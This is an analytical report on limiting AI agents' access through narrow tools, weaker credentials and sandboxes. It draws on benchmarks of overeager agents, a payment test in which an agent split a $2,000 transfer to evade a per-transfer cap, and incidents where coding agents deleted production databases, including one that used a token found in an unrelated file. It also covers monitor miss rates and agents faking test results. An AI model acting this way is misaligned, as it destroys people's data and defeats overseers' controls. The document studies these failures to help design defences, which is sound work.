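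Code-Kit helped less when the agent had to run or test a function. In those tasks, smolagents changed its environment in 16% of runs with Code-Kit, up from 11% without a remedy. Typical changes were installing packages or altering the project's version history. For OpenHands, the rate of such changes fell from 53% to 35%, which is still high. Both agents also used excessive time or computing power slightly more often, for example by repeating a test that had already passed.

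Do and colleagues explain that none of their tools restricts what happens when an agent runs code. They designed the tools on the assumption that the danger lies in imprecise editing. With another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the share of OpenHands runs that used excessive resources rose from 0.2% to 19% across all tasks, even as most other problems became less frequent. A developer who wants to control what code does when it runs also needs to limit the environment, because a tool that runs code is general by nature.

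These last figures are less reliable than the counts of changed files. The researchers found file changes by comparing the project before and after each run, but a language model judged environment changes, resource use and task success from the logs. In a sample of 200 runs, the model's judgments of environment changes matched people's 92.5% of the time. But violations were so rare in that sample that never reporting one would also have matched people's judgments most of the time. After correcting for this, agreement was no better than chance. On task success, the model's judgments matched people's in 72% of cases.

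The study counts violations without grading their severity. In one test, Claude Code left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs on these tasks. Most such files are test scripts and drafts, which are a nuisance but easy to delete. Overwriting a source file, as in the earlier example, is much worse, but the two are counted on separate measures and each counts as one violation.

### Coding products with the same broad access

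*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one of its 500 scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file that holds the only copy of the company's database address and access key. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

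The researchers count a run as overeager if the agent changes something or reads a sensitive file without the authority to do so. Only completed actions count, so proposing a deletion doesn't. The table gives the share of overeager runs for four coding products with the same three models. The last column is the average share of tasks completed.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
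|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |

How often agents overstepped depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permission design. They class OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing and the other three products as permissive. If they are right, asking did not reduce the number of tasks completed, since OpenHands also completed the most.

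This study doesn't vary how narrow the tools are. All four products can run shell commands, and they differ in prompts, file tools and other software. Permission design is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. OpenHands also looked much worse in Do and colleagues' experiment, where it had the highest rate of environment changes when running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a product.

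A higher overall rate of forbidden actions didn't mean more critical ones either. The researchers labelled some forbidden actions critical, such as destroying the only copy of a key. In Claude Code, Sonnet had by far the highest overall rate but triggered 14 critical violations, whereas GLM-4.6 triggered 39 at less than half Sonnet's overall rate. OpenHands had no critical violations with Sonnet or MiniMax and ten with GLM-4.6. A company that chose a model for Claude Code by overall rate alone would have picked the wrong one for avoiding critical violations.

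Stating in the prompt what the agent was allowed to do had a large effect in a smaller test of 76 scenarios. Claude Code overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs with that statement, depending on the model, and in 15.8% to 21.1% without it. In the full benchmark, which also varied the files, the wording and the distractions, stating the limits lowered the rate by only about three percentage points for the two models tested. Clear instructions seem worthwhile, but they don't reduce the damage an agent could do if it oversteps.

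An automatic rule classified runs as overeager or not. In a check of 50 runs, people agreed with 19 of the 25 it flagged and found no overeager runs among the other 25. The six false positives all came from one category, which makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios, so correcting such errors would lower any rate in the table by at most three percentage points.

Replacing the shell in these products with narrow tools wouldn't necessarily have saved the settings file, because the developer's choice of operation matters more in this case than whether the tool looks narrow. A tool that deletes one named file would have let the agent make the same mistake in five calls. A tool that deletes only recognised junk would have prevented it, and one that moves files to a recoverable folder would have made it easy to undo.

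### A payment tool with a limit on each transfer

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested agents that had a narrow tool for transferring money in a simulated bank. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. None of the requests came from an attacker. Some were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

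The table gives the share of cases in which the agent broke the rules or tried to.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Both are old open models, and Mistral 7B is very small, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. The experiment is more useful for showing that a limit on each call can miss an action split across several calls. In one run, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and the agent made two $1,000 transfers, each of which would have passed a check on the amount.

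Even software that tracks earlier transfers may not be able to enforce the rule against splitting, because two genuine $1,000 invoices look the same as one $2,000 payment split in half. Yu and colleagues present the split payment as an illustration, not a measured rate.

To distinguish attempts from completed violations, the experiment used one version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers and another that recorded them but let them through. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed a violation in 41% in the permissive one. The figures come from separate runs, so they don't mean that blocking stopped half of the attempts.

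The difference between the versions is hard to explain. In the $2,000 example, the agent split the payment in the permissive version but tried to send it all at once in the blocking one. Yet the researchers say that agents saw the same information in both versions, and they set the models to avoid random variation in their answers, so the agent's first call should have been the same in both.

The paper's main claim is that access to a tool makes models break rules they otherwise follow. According to its abstract, both models complied perfectly when they could only reply in text. The results support this for Llama, but Mistral's text-only answers broke the policy in 2% of cases with claimed authority, 18% of arithmetic cases and 18% of emergency cases. Its rate in emergency cases was the same with the tool.

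This experiment varied whether the agent could act at all, and no agent had a shell, so it can't show whether the payment tool was safer than broader access. An agent with a shell and the same bank login could also have split the payment, and might have had other ways to move the money.

### Hiding risky tools until a task needs them

Agents in the payment test could see the transfer tool from the start. Iyer and Suresh Babu tested whether agents are safer when a risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has authorised it. Their method changes the list of tools the agent sees from step to step but leaves the tools themselves the same.

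Their method also has a setting that trades convenience against risk. When several routes lead to the same goal, the software scores each one and takes the lowest score:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk penalty

The developer chooses *λ*, the weight given to risk. As before, the penalty is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an irreversible one. The method also allows steps to count for different amounts, but the experiments counted every step as 1.

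Suppose the goal is to take a customer off the active list. The agent could delete the record in one step, which scores 1 + 4*λ*, or search for the customer, read the record and archive it in three steps, which scores 3 + *λ*. If *λ* is 0, the software ignores risk and chooses deletion because it is shorter. Once *λ* is above two thirds, the safer route has the lower score and the software chooses it instead. On the researchers' benchmark, the switch to safer routes happened at *λ* values between 0.5 and 1.

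The default setting is 2. At that setting, a read-only route ranks above a route with one irreversible step if it is fewer than eight steps longer. The main drawback of the safer route is its extra steps, which cost money and give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If the goal requires an irreversible action, such as sending an email, no safer route exists, so the software waits for authorisation before showing the tool.

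Iyer and Suresh Babu report that, with the method, agents no longer saw high-risk tools without authorisation, and planted instructions no longer led them to call those tools. Agents still completed tasks that required an authorised risky action. The researchers found the same pattern with seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B.

The safety result follows almost directly from the design, since an attacker can't make the agent use a hidden tool if the platform blocks every call to it. This protection is still valuable because it doesn't depend on the model refusing. But the result only shows that the mechanism works, and doesn't estimate how much harm it would prevent in a company.

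The result on completed tasks is more informative, because a system can look safe just by hiding every tool. The researchers measured over-blocking as the share of tasks that failed because a needed tool never appeared. The method relies on an accurate description of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Two people labelled the risks in the benchmark and chose the higher level when they disagreed. In a company with hundreds of tools, a missing entry could hide a tool that a task needs, and a risk label set too low could expose a dangerous tool too early.

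### When a narrow tool fails

A narrow tool protects much less if the agent switches to a broader one whenever it runs into trouble. In the privilege test by Yang, Bu and colleagues, some models did this even when another narrow tool would have worked.

Bechard and colleagues point out that the scripts the ServiceNow agents created to get around missing tools were also harder to audit than the requests they replaced. A reviewer learns much less from the log entry "create script" than from "read problem record".

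Do and colleagues describe an agent that tried to use a narrow tool for a general job. The user wanted to delete Python files with broken imports. The agent had a tool for replacing the body of a function, and it tried to use that tool to write a deletion program into a temporary file and then run it. Its attempts kept failing until it reached its step limit. Because the tool accepts code as an argument, an agent that also has any way to run that code has nearly as much power as it would with a shell.

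If a connection fails while an agent is reading a file, falling back on another program to read the same file may be harmless and helpful. Falling back becomes a security problem when the second tool has powers that the task doesn't need. A developer can let agents recover from errors by offering a second tool with the same limits as the first, or by returning an error that explains how to correct the call.

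None of these experiments counts unwanted actions both with a narrow catalogue alone and with the same catalogue plus a shell. That comparison would show how often agents use the shell to get around the catalogue's limits. ServiceNow compared a catalogue against a shell, and Do and colleagues added tools to agents that kept their general ones. The risk that agents will fall back on general tools is well established, but its size in ordinary work is not.

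### What the experiments are too small to detect

In ServiceNow's audit, narrow tools would have prevented about 15 unrequested writes per 1,000 tasks that only required finding information. Across all tasks, agents with shell access completed about 386 more per 1,000 than agents with narrow tools. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, but they suggest that a company using the narrow tools would complete far fewer tasks in order to avoid a small number of one-record errors. If those were the only errors, few companies would choose that set of tools for safety.

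The case for narrower tools therefore depends largely on rare disasters, such as an agent emptying a customer table. If no such disaster occurs in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For the 2,911 shell runs, that is about one in 970. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the four models attempted the same tasks, so the runs were not fully independent.

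The audit can't distinguish between disaster rates that would lead many companies to different decisions, as the break-even formula from the worked example shows. Suppose a shell agent empties a table of 10,000 customers once in 970 tasks, and an agent with the capped tool wrongly archives 20 customers equally often. With ServiceNow's average difference in completed work, the catalogue is worth having if a completed task is worth less than about 27 lost records, or about $53 at $2 per record. If disasters happen once in 10,000 tasks, the threshold falls to about $5.

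A larger test of about 30,000 runs, if none ended in disaster, would support a disaster rate below one in 10,000. At the average cost of ServiceNow's shell runs, the model fees would be roughly $15,000, which a large software company could afford. The test would also need a program that compares the whole platform before and after each run, to find damage nobody had thought to look for.

Even that would measure only ordinary mistakes, not how often an agent fails when an attacker searches for wording that will cause a failure.

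## Incident reports: which accidents a narrower tool would have prevented

Between July 2025 and November 2026, coding agents destroyed databases, files or a server in five accidents of a kind too rare for those experiments to detect. The agents were doing ordinary jobs, and no attacker was involved. Well-designed narrow tools could have prevented all five accidents, but a credential with fewer permissions would have prevented at least four, often while letting the agent do more useful work. The accidents are therefore better evidence against giving agents broad access to live systems than for narrow tools.

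To judge fairly whether a narrower tool would have prevented an accident, we should consider whether a developer who knew only the agent's task might have written that tool, and whether the agent could still have done the task with it. It is easy to design a tool that prevents an accident after the accident has happened.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its database on 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token, found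 one in a file unrelated to the job, and used `curl` to send Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request.

Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation, and the volume's backups disappeared too. Rules against destructive actions in the agent's prompt didn't prevent this. ServiceNow's shell agents got their high scores by making the same kind of API request.

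News reports differ on how the agent got its access. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had permission to work with production-level access. But Crane and Railway, the parties involved, both say that it found a stored token. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's version and adds that the token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available.

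Crane and Railway still disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane created the token only to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, tied to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to pick.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit which resources a token can reach, but Abdelwahab doesn't say they limit which operations it can perform. With a staging-only token, the request would probably have failed. But if the domains belonged to live services, the token had to cover production, and it would presumably have allowed `volumeDelete` there too. Crane needed a token that could only edit domains.

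Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard. Had that been in place, the company could have undone the deletion whatever tools the agent had.

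Narrow tools for editing code and changing staging settings would have prevented the deletion, because the agent couldn't have read the unrelated file or sent the request. It would have had to report the login problem to a person. A generic API tool with a staging login would probably also have been enough, since the agent couldn't have swapped in the token it found. A sandbox containing only the project's files would have prevented the deletion if the token was stored elsewhere.

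### Prisma and Supabase: a live database in the wrong argument

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a developer's personal website, hosted on Supabase, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent had a direct connection to the database and permission to run commands and fix problems with its structure and content.

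The agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's structure, called migrations. Prisma can work out what the structure should be by replaying all earlier migrations in a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url` argument, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

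The command reset all 22 tables. The site lost its user accounts and reviews, nearly 130 records about the tools it listed, and 21 comparison setups. Two tables vanished because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Prisma's makers already knew about the danger. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), on the company's blog, explains that Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosts don't allow this, so someone has to supply an address. The documentation warned users not to supply the live database's address. The company had also added a safeguard, described in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, that requires agents to get explicit permission before running `prisma migrate reset`, which openly erases a database. The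 July accident came through `migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison.

A narrow tool called `plan_migration`, with both addresses fixed in its code, would have prevented the accident. A developer could have written it without foreseeing this mistake, by following OpenAI's advice not to make a model fill in what the application already knows.

Prisma 8, the latest version, removes the hazard in a similar way. It plans a migration by comparing two recorded versions of the structure without connecting to a database, so there is no shadow address to get wrong. Madden argues that warnings don't work on agents, partly because many error messages name the option that overrides them. In one case he cites, an agent dropped 87 tables while trying to change one field, because a settings file pointed at the production database and the software didn't check.

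Prisma's makers want customers to adopt the new version, but the mechanism is sound for this kind of accident. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

A read-only login would also have prevented the wipe, though the agent could then only have prepared the changes for a person to apply. Giving the agent a copy of the database would have interfered least with its work, because it could have done the whole job there and the wipe would have destroyed only the copy.

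### Windows junctions: 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 *junctions* (Windows folders that are pointers to other folders), which pointed to the live files.

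The agent cleaned up with a script it had written, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. The script treated Windows junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, including some 7,300 that were due for deletion and 48,218 that were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds. The script also damaged the project's version history, which the developer would have needed to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes that history as unrecoverable. The only source for the story is one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

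A narrow tool might easily have failed here. Suppose a developer had written `delete_test_files(path)` to refuse any path outside the test folder. The junctions were inside that folder, so their paths would have passed the check. The tool would also have had to check where each junction led, and a developer who hadn't thought of junctions might have left that out.

Read-only access to the live files needs no such foresight. It would have stopped the script and blocked nothing useful, because the developer didn't want the agent to change those files anyway. A sandbox with real copies instead of junctions would also have worked, as long as it kept the agent inside it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports that it deleted files outside the project folder, although the user had expected it to stay inside.

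Even a simple delete tool is safer than a shell when the shell changes the meaning of a command. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. In a shell, `~` stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that instead. A tool that takes its argument literally would have removed only the stray folder. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, which would also have limited the damage.

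Willison (2026) quotes a similar finding by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whose team investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. The model had tried to set `$HOME`, which holds the home folder's location, to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. This happened most often when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox.

### A reboot and a code freeze

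*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, a November 2026 report to OpenAI by lasertiger, describes damage from a much simpler request. According to the report, the user wanted Codex, running the GPT-6 Sol model on a Linux machine at AWS, to reboot a server. Codex instead destroyed systemd, the software that starts and manages a server's other programs, and the server's containers, which hold applications. It also ran unrelated scripts. lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000. This is one user's account, but the main judgement doesn't depend on which commands did the damage.

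Rebooting is a single operation with no arguments to choose, so a developer could easily have foreseen the need for a `reboot_server` tool. An agent with only that tool couldn't have touched systemd or the containers. A cloud credential that permits only reboots would have given the same protection if the agent had worked from another machine. A sandbox would have done little, because the user wanted the agent to act on the server itself. With the narrow tool, though, the agent can't repair a server that doesn't come back after the reboot, and has to hand the problem to a person.

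The earliest of the five accidents happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service for building software with AI. According to Madden, an agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still make changes. Removing that ability during the freeze, through either the tools or the login, would have prevented the wipe. It would not have blocked any legitimate work on the production system, since the freeze had already ruled that work out.

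### Comparing the protections

The table answers the same questions for each accident. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, and nobody has tested them.

| Accident | Narrow tools and no shell | Weaker credential | Sandbox | Could the agent still have done the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it | Perhaps, if the token didn't need to cover production | Would have prevented it if the token lay outside | Probably, once a person had fixed the login |
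| Prisma and Supabase | Would have prevented it if the code supplied the addresses | Read-only login would have prevented it | Copy of the database would have prevented it | Yes, on a copy; with a read-only login, a person would apply the changes |
| Windows junctions | Only if the delete tool checked where junctions led | Read-only access to live files would have prevented it | Real copies would have prevented it | Yes, but not without some way to run code |
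| Codex server | Reboot tool would have prevented it | Permission only to reboot would have prevented it | Little help | Yes, unless a plain reboot failed |
| Replit | Would have prevented it if no tool could change production | Read-only login would have prevented it | Separate database would have prevented it | Yes, for any work the freeze allowed |

The protections differ more in how much useful work they would have blocked than in which accidents they would have prevented. The agents in the Prisma and junction cases had to write and test code, and in Microsoft's experiment the shell's lead was greatest on software engineering. Without the shell, the agents probably could not have done much of their other work, whereas read-only access or a copy would have let them do most of it. For the reboot, the narrow tool is the better choice because the task is a single known operation.

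A catalogue of tools also prevents deletion only if none of its tools can delete. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server to customers and writes that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Railway's built-in agent also works from a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab says it submits every destructive step for the user to review. Yet johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, reports that this agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The disk held about 400 MB of production database backups.

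The user doesn't say whether the agent showed the deletion for review first, so it's unclear whether the review step failed or the user approved the deletion without understanding it. Either way, the agent didn't need the ability to delete anything to analyse an error. Read-only diagnostic tools would have prevented the loss, though a person would then have had to make any repairs.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

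The largest collection of such accidents comes from Cyera, which sells data security products. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions of system failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to research the records, remove irrelevant ones and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

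| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
| Weak access control, bypassed safeguards or misuse of higher privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They may have counted some cases in more than one category.

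Narrow tools would help with some of these categories much more than others. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the deletions overwhelmingly to coding agents that didn't have to ask for confirmation, and a catalogue without a delete tool could have prevented many of them. Some of the access-control cases would also have been easy to prevent. A tool that could only close positions would have prevented one case, in which a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, between two of the user's wallets.

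The financial cases include three $47,000 bills from agents stuck in loops. A spending cap would address these better than narrower tools would. Narrow tools help least with the hidden errors, because an agent that is allowed to write a progress report can write a false one, however strictly the tool checks the report's format.

Other cases among the 188 have little to do with the choice between a shell and narrow tools. They include robotaxis that froze in traffic and a customer-service system whose operator left its database open to the public.

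Cyera also benefits if companies think the problem is large. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes the launch of its product Agent Guardian. That is a reason to check how the firm selects and describes its cases, though it doesn't make them false. For example, Cyera writes that some recent PocketOS data was permanently lost, but Railway had recovered the data a month before Cyera published the study.

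### No accident rate

Incident reports show that agents can do catastrophic damage without an attacker, so the error rate in the worked example isn't zero. The reports can't be used to estimate that rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without an accident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The risk per task could still have fallen during that rise. For example, it would have halved if accidents rose fivefold while companies gave agents ten times as many tasks.

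The reports also can't show that a shell is more dangerous per task than a narrow set of tools. All five accidents involved agents with broad access, but coding agents nearly always have a shell. Suppose agents with shells do 98% of this kind of work. Even if narrow-tool agents were equally accident-prone, there would be about a 90% chance that five randomly chosen accidents all involved a shell. The 98% is invented, but the real share is probably high.

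Incident collections record the damage done by broad access but almost none of the work lost to narrow tools. An agent that wipes a database in nine seconds makes the news, but one that can't order a laptop because it lacks the tool doesn't. The collections also miss damage that is less visible. Halamish and Tokarev believe companies greatly under-report leaked secrets and improper access, because they can often fix these privately and sometimes never notice them.

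Even first-hand reports can blame the wrong software. One developer reported that Claude Code kept erasing unsaved changes to a project, then found that a tool he had built himself was responsible. Agents' explanations of their own actions need similar caution. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model produces such an explanation in response to a question, and it may not describe what led to the action. The request that Railway received is much better evidence. Companies that want others to learn from their accidents would help most by publishing that kind of record, along with the number of tasks their agents had completed before the accident.

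## Limiting the environment instead of the tool: reports from deployed products

The main alternative to narrow tools is to let the agent keep its shell but restrict what the shell can reach. The agent can then run any program, but in an environment that contains only one project's files, connects only to approved websites, and holds limited credentials or none. This suits agents that have to run code, including several of those in the accidents above. It works much less well when the agent's job is to change something valuable outside the environment.

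### Three products with different isolation

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares three products in which an agent can run code. The company's engineers write that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage from a failure keeps growing because agents are given more access. They have therefore put most of their effort into limiting what the agent can reach.

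| Product in May 2026 | What the agent can do | What its code can damage | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, temporary container | Run code and create files on Anthropic's servers | A container that lasts for one session | Nothing |
| Claude Code, local sandbox | Run commands on the user's machine | The project folder | Shell commands that need an exception |
| Claude Cowork, virtual machine | Run code on files in folders the user selects | Those folders | Which folders to share |

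The temporary container is the safest of the three and the least useful. Code that runs there can't access the user's files, so it can't repair a project on the user's computer, and it can't save a workspace for the next session.

Claude Code needs that access. Its sandbox lets commands read files, but they can write only in the project folder and a few other permitted places, and they can't connect to a new website without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system applies these limits to every program a command starts. The sandbox therefore works however the agent writes the command, unlike a filter on the command's text. It needs both file and network limits, because an agent with an open network could send out any password it can read. With these settings, PocketOS's agent might still have found the stored token, and only the network limit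 would have stopped the agent from using it.

Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command before approving it. Anthropic therefore gave the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine contained only a settings folder and the files the user had chosen to share, and passwords stayed outside it.

Anthropic has since changed this design. According to its guide *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers since October 2026 and reach the user's folders through a desktop app. The guide warns that isolation controls where the agent's code runs, but not what the agent reads or does through email, connected apps and shared folders. The same is true of the May designs. Anthropic had already moved locally installed MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some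 must work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. The virtual machine can't limit what those tools do, so their safety depends on how narrow they are and which credentials they have.

### What the 93%, 84% and 83% figures measure

Before the sandbox, Claude Code asked for permission to change files, run most commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 7% of the requests were bad, a perfectly careful user would also have approved 93%.

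Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested carelessness directly. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people tiring of reviewing. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with more to lose might do better. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may review more carefully when they get fewer, larger questions, although the plans may just contain more to object to.

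*Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in use inside Anthropic, because commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without approval. The figure doesn't measure accidents. Fewer prompts are an improvement if the sandbox contains only things the user is willing to lose. They might also keep people more alert for the prompts that remain, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

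The 83% figure comes from "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that seem dangerous and unauthorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this check missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

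In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the check missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked when requests were deliberately ambiguous, partly because it doesn't review edits to files inside the project.

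The automatic check still seems better than a tired person. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 137 of the 143 that people refused. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its feature is safe. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

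In the security argument's terms, the check lowers the error rate *p* but leaves the blast radius *B* unchanged. In the worked example, an agent with SQL lost an average of 100 records per task. If the check stopped 83% of those errors, the average would fall to 17, compared with 0.2 for the capped tool. The agent would still complete nearly all of its tasks, because the check wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of ordinary actions. The break-even value of a completed task would fall from 285 lost records to about 48, or from $570 to $96, which makes SQL with a check considerably more attractive than SQL alone. But a bad statement that gets past the check can still empty the whole table, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

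### What isolation costs

Restricting the environment also prevents agents from completing some tasks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the strictest policy they tested, the agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could connect only to approved websites. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

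Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that loss came from removing administrator rights, which by itself lowered success to 66.9%. Adding the file and network limits lowered it by less than two more points. A developer might therefore recover much of the loss by giving the agent administrator rights on a disposable virtual machine, while still limiting which outside files and websites it can reach. The researchers didn't test that arrangement.

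These losses are smaller than the 35 to 40 points that agents lost with ServiceNow's ready-made catalogues, and they overlap with the 5 to 25 points in Microsoft's experiment. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only rough. Still, one would expect smaller losses in coding work, since an agent in a sandbox can often find another way to do a job. The agents in this test, for example, built a blocked program from its source code, and such workarounds explain much of the extra cost.

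A company could also find many of the problems a proposed policy would cause by first running a few ordinary jobs under it, without an agent. Under the strictest policy, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still ran, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how much harm they prevented.

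A sandbox also has to stay on to be useful. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined six major coding products and found that five offered a sandbox, but only two turned it on by default. They also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 41 of these, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, for example because it blocked a project's tests or protected nothing inside its boundary. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

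Settings that look like firm limits may not apply everywhere either. Anthropic's documentation for administrators describes a list of folders that users may share with the agent, but on Windows devices the list doesn't confine shell commands in coding sessions.

### The credential as the control point

Bechard and colleagues argue that credentials are the effective way to limit agents on business platforms. An agent allowed to use `curl` can reach the platform's whole API, and if `curl` is forbidden, the agent sends the same requests from a short script. A service account with a limited role restricts the agent in either case, because the platform refuses any request outside that role. They recommend read-only credentials for tasks that only look things up, and a log kept by the platform.

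Bechard and colleagues grant that narrow tools have real advantages. A schema restricts what the agent can send, a developer can permit or forbid each tool separately, and a reviewer can read the log without interpreting shell commands. The reviewer can understand an entry such as `archive_customer(id=4182)` by itself, but can learn little from `python fix.py` unless somebody kept the script. They point out, however, that these advantages last only while the tool catalogue covers the work. Their narrow-tool agents had shown this limit by writing server scripts.

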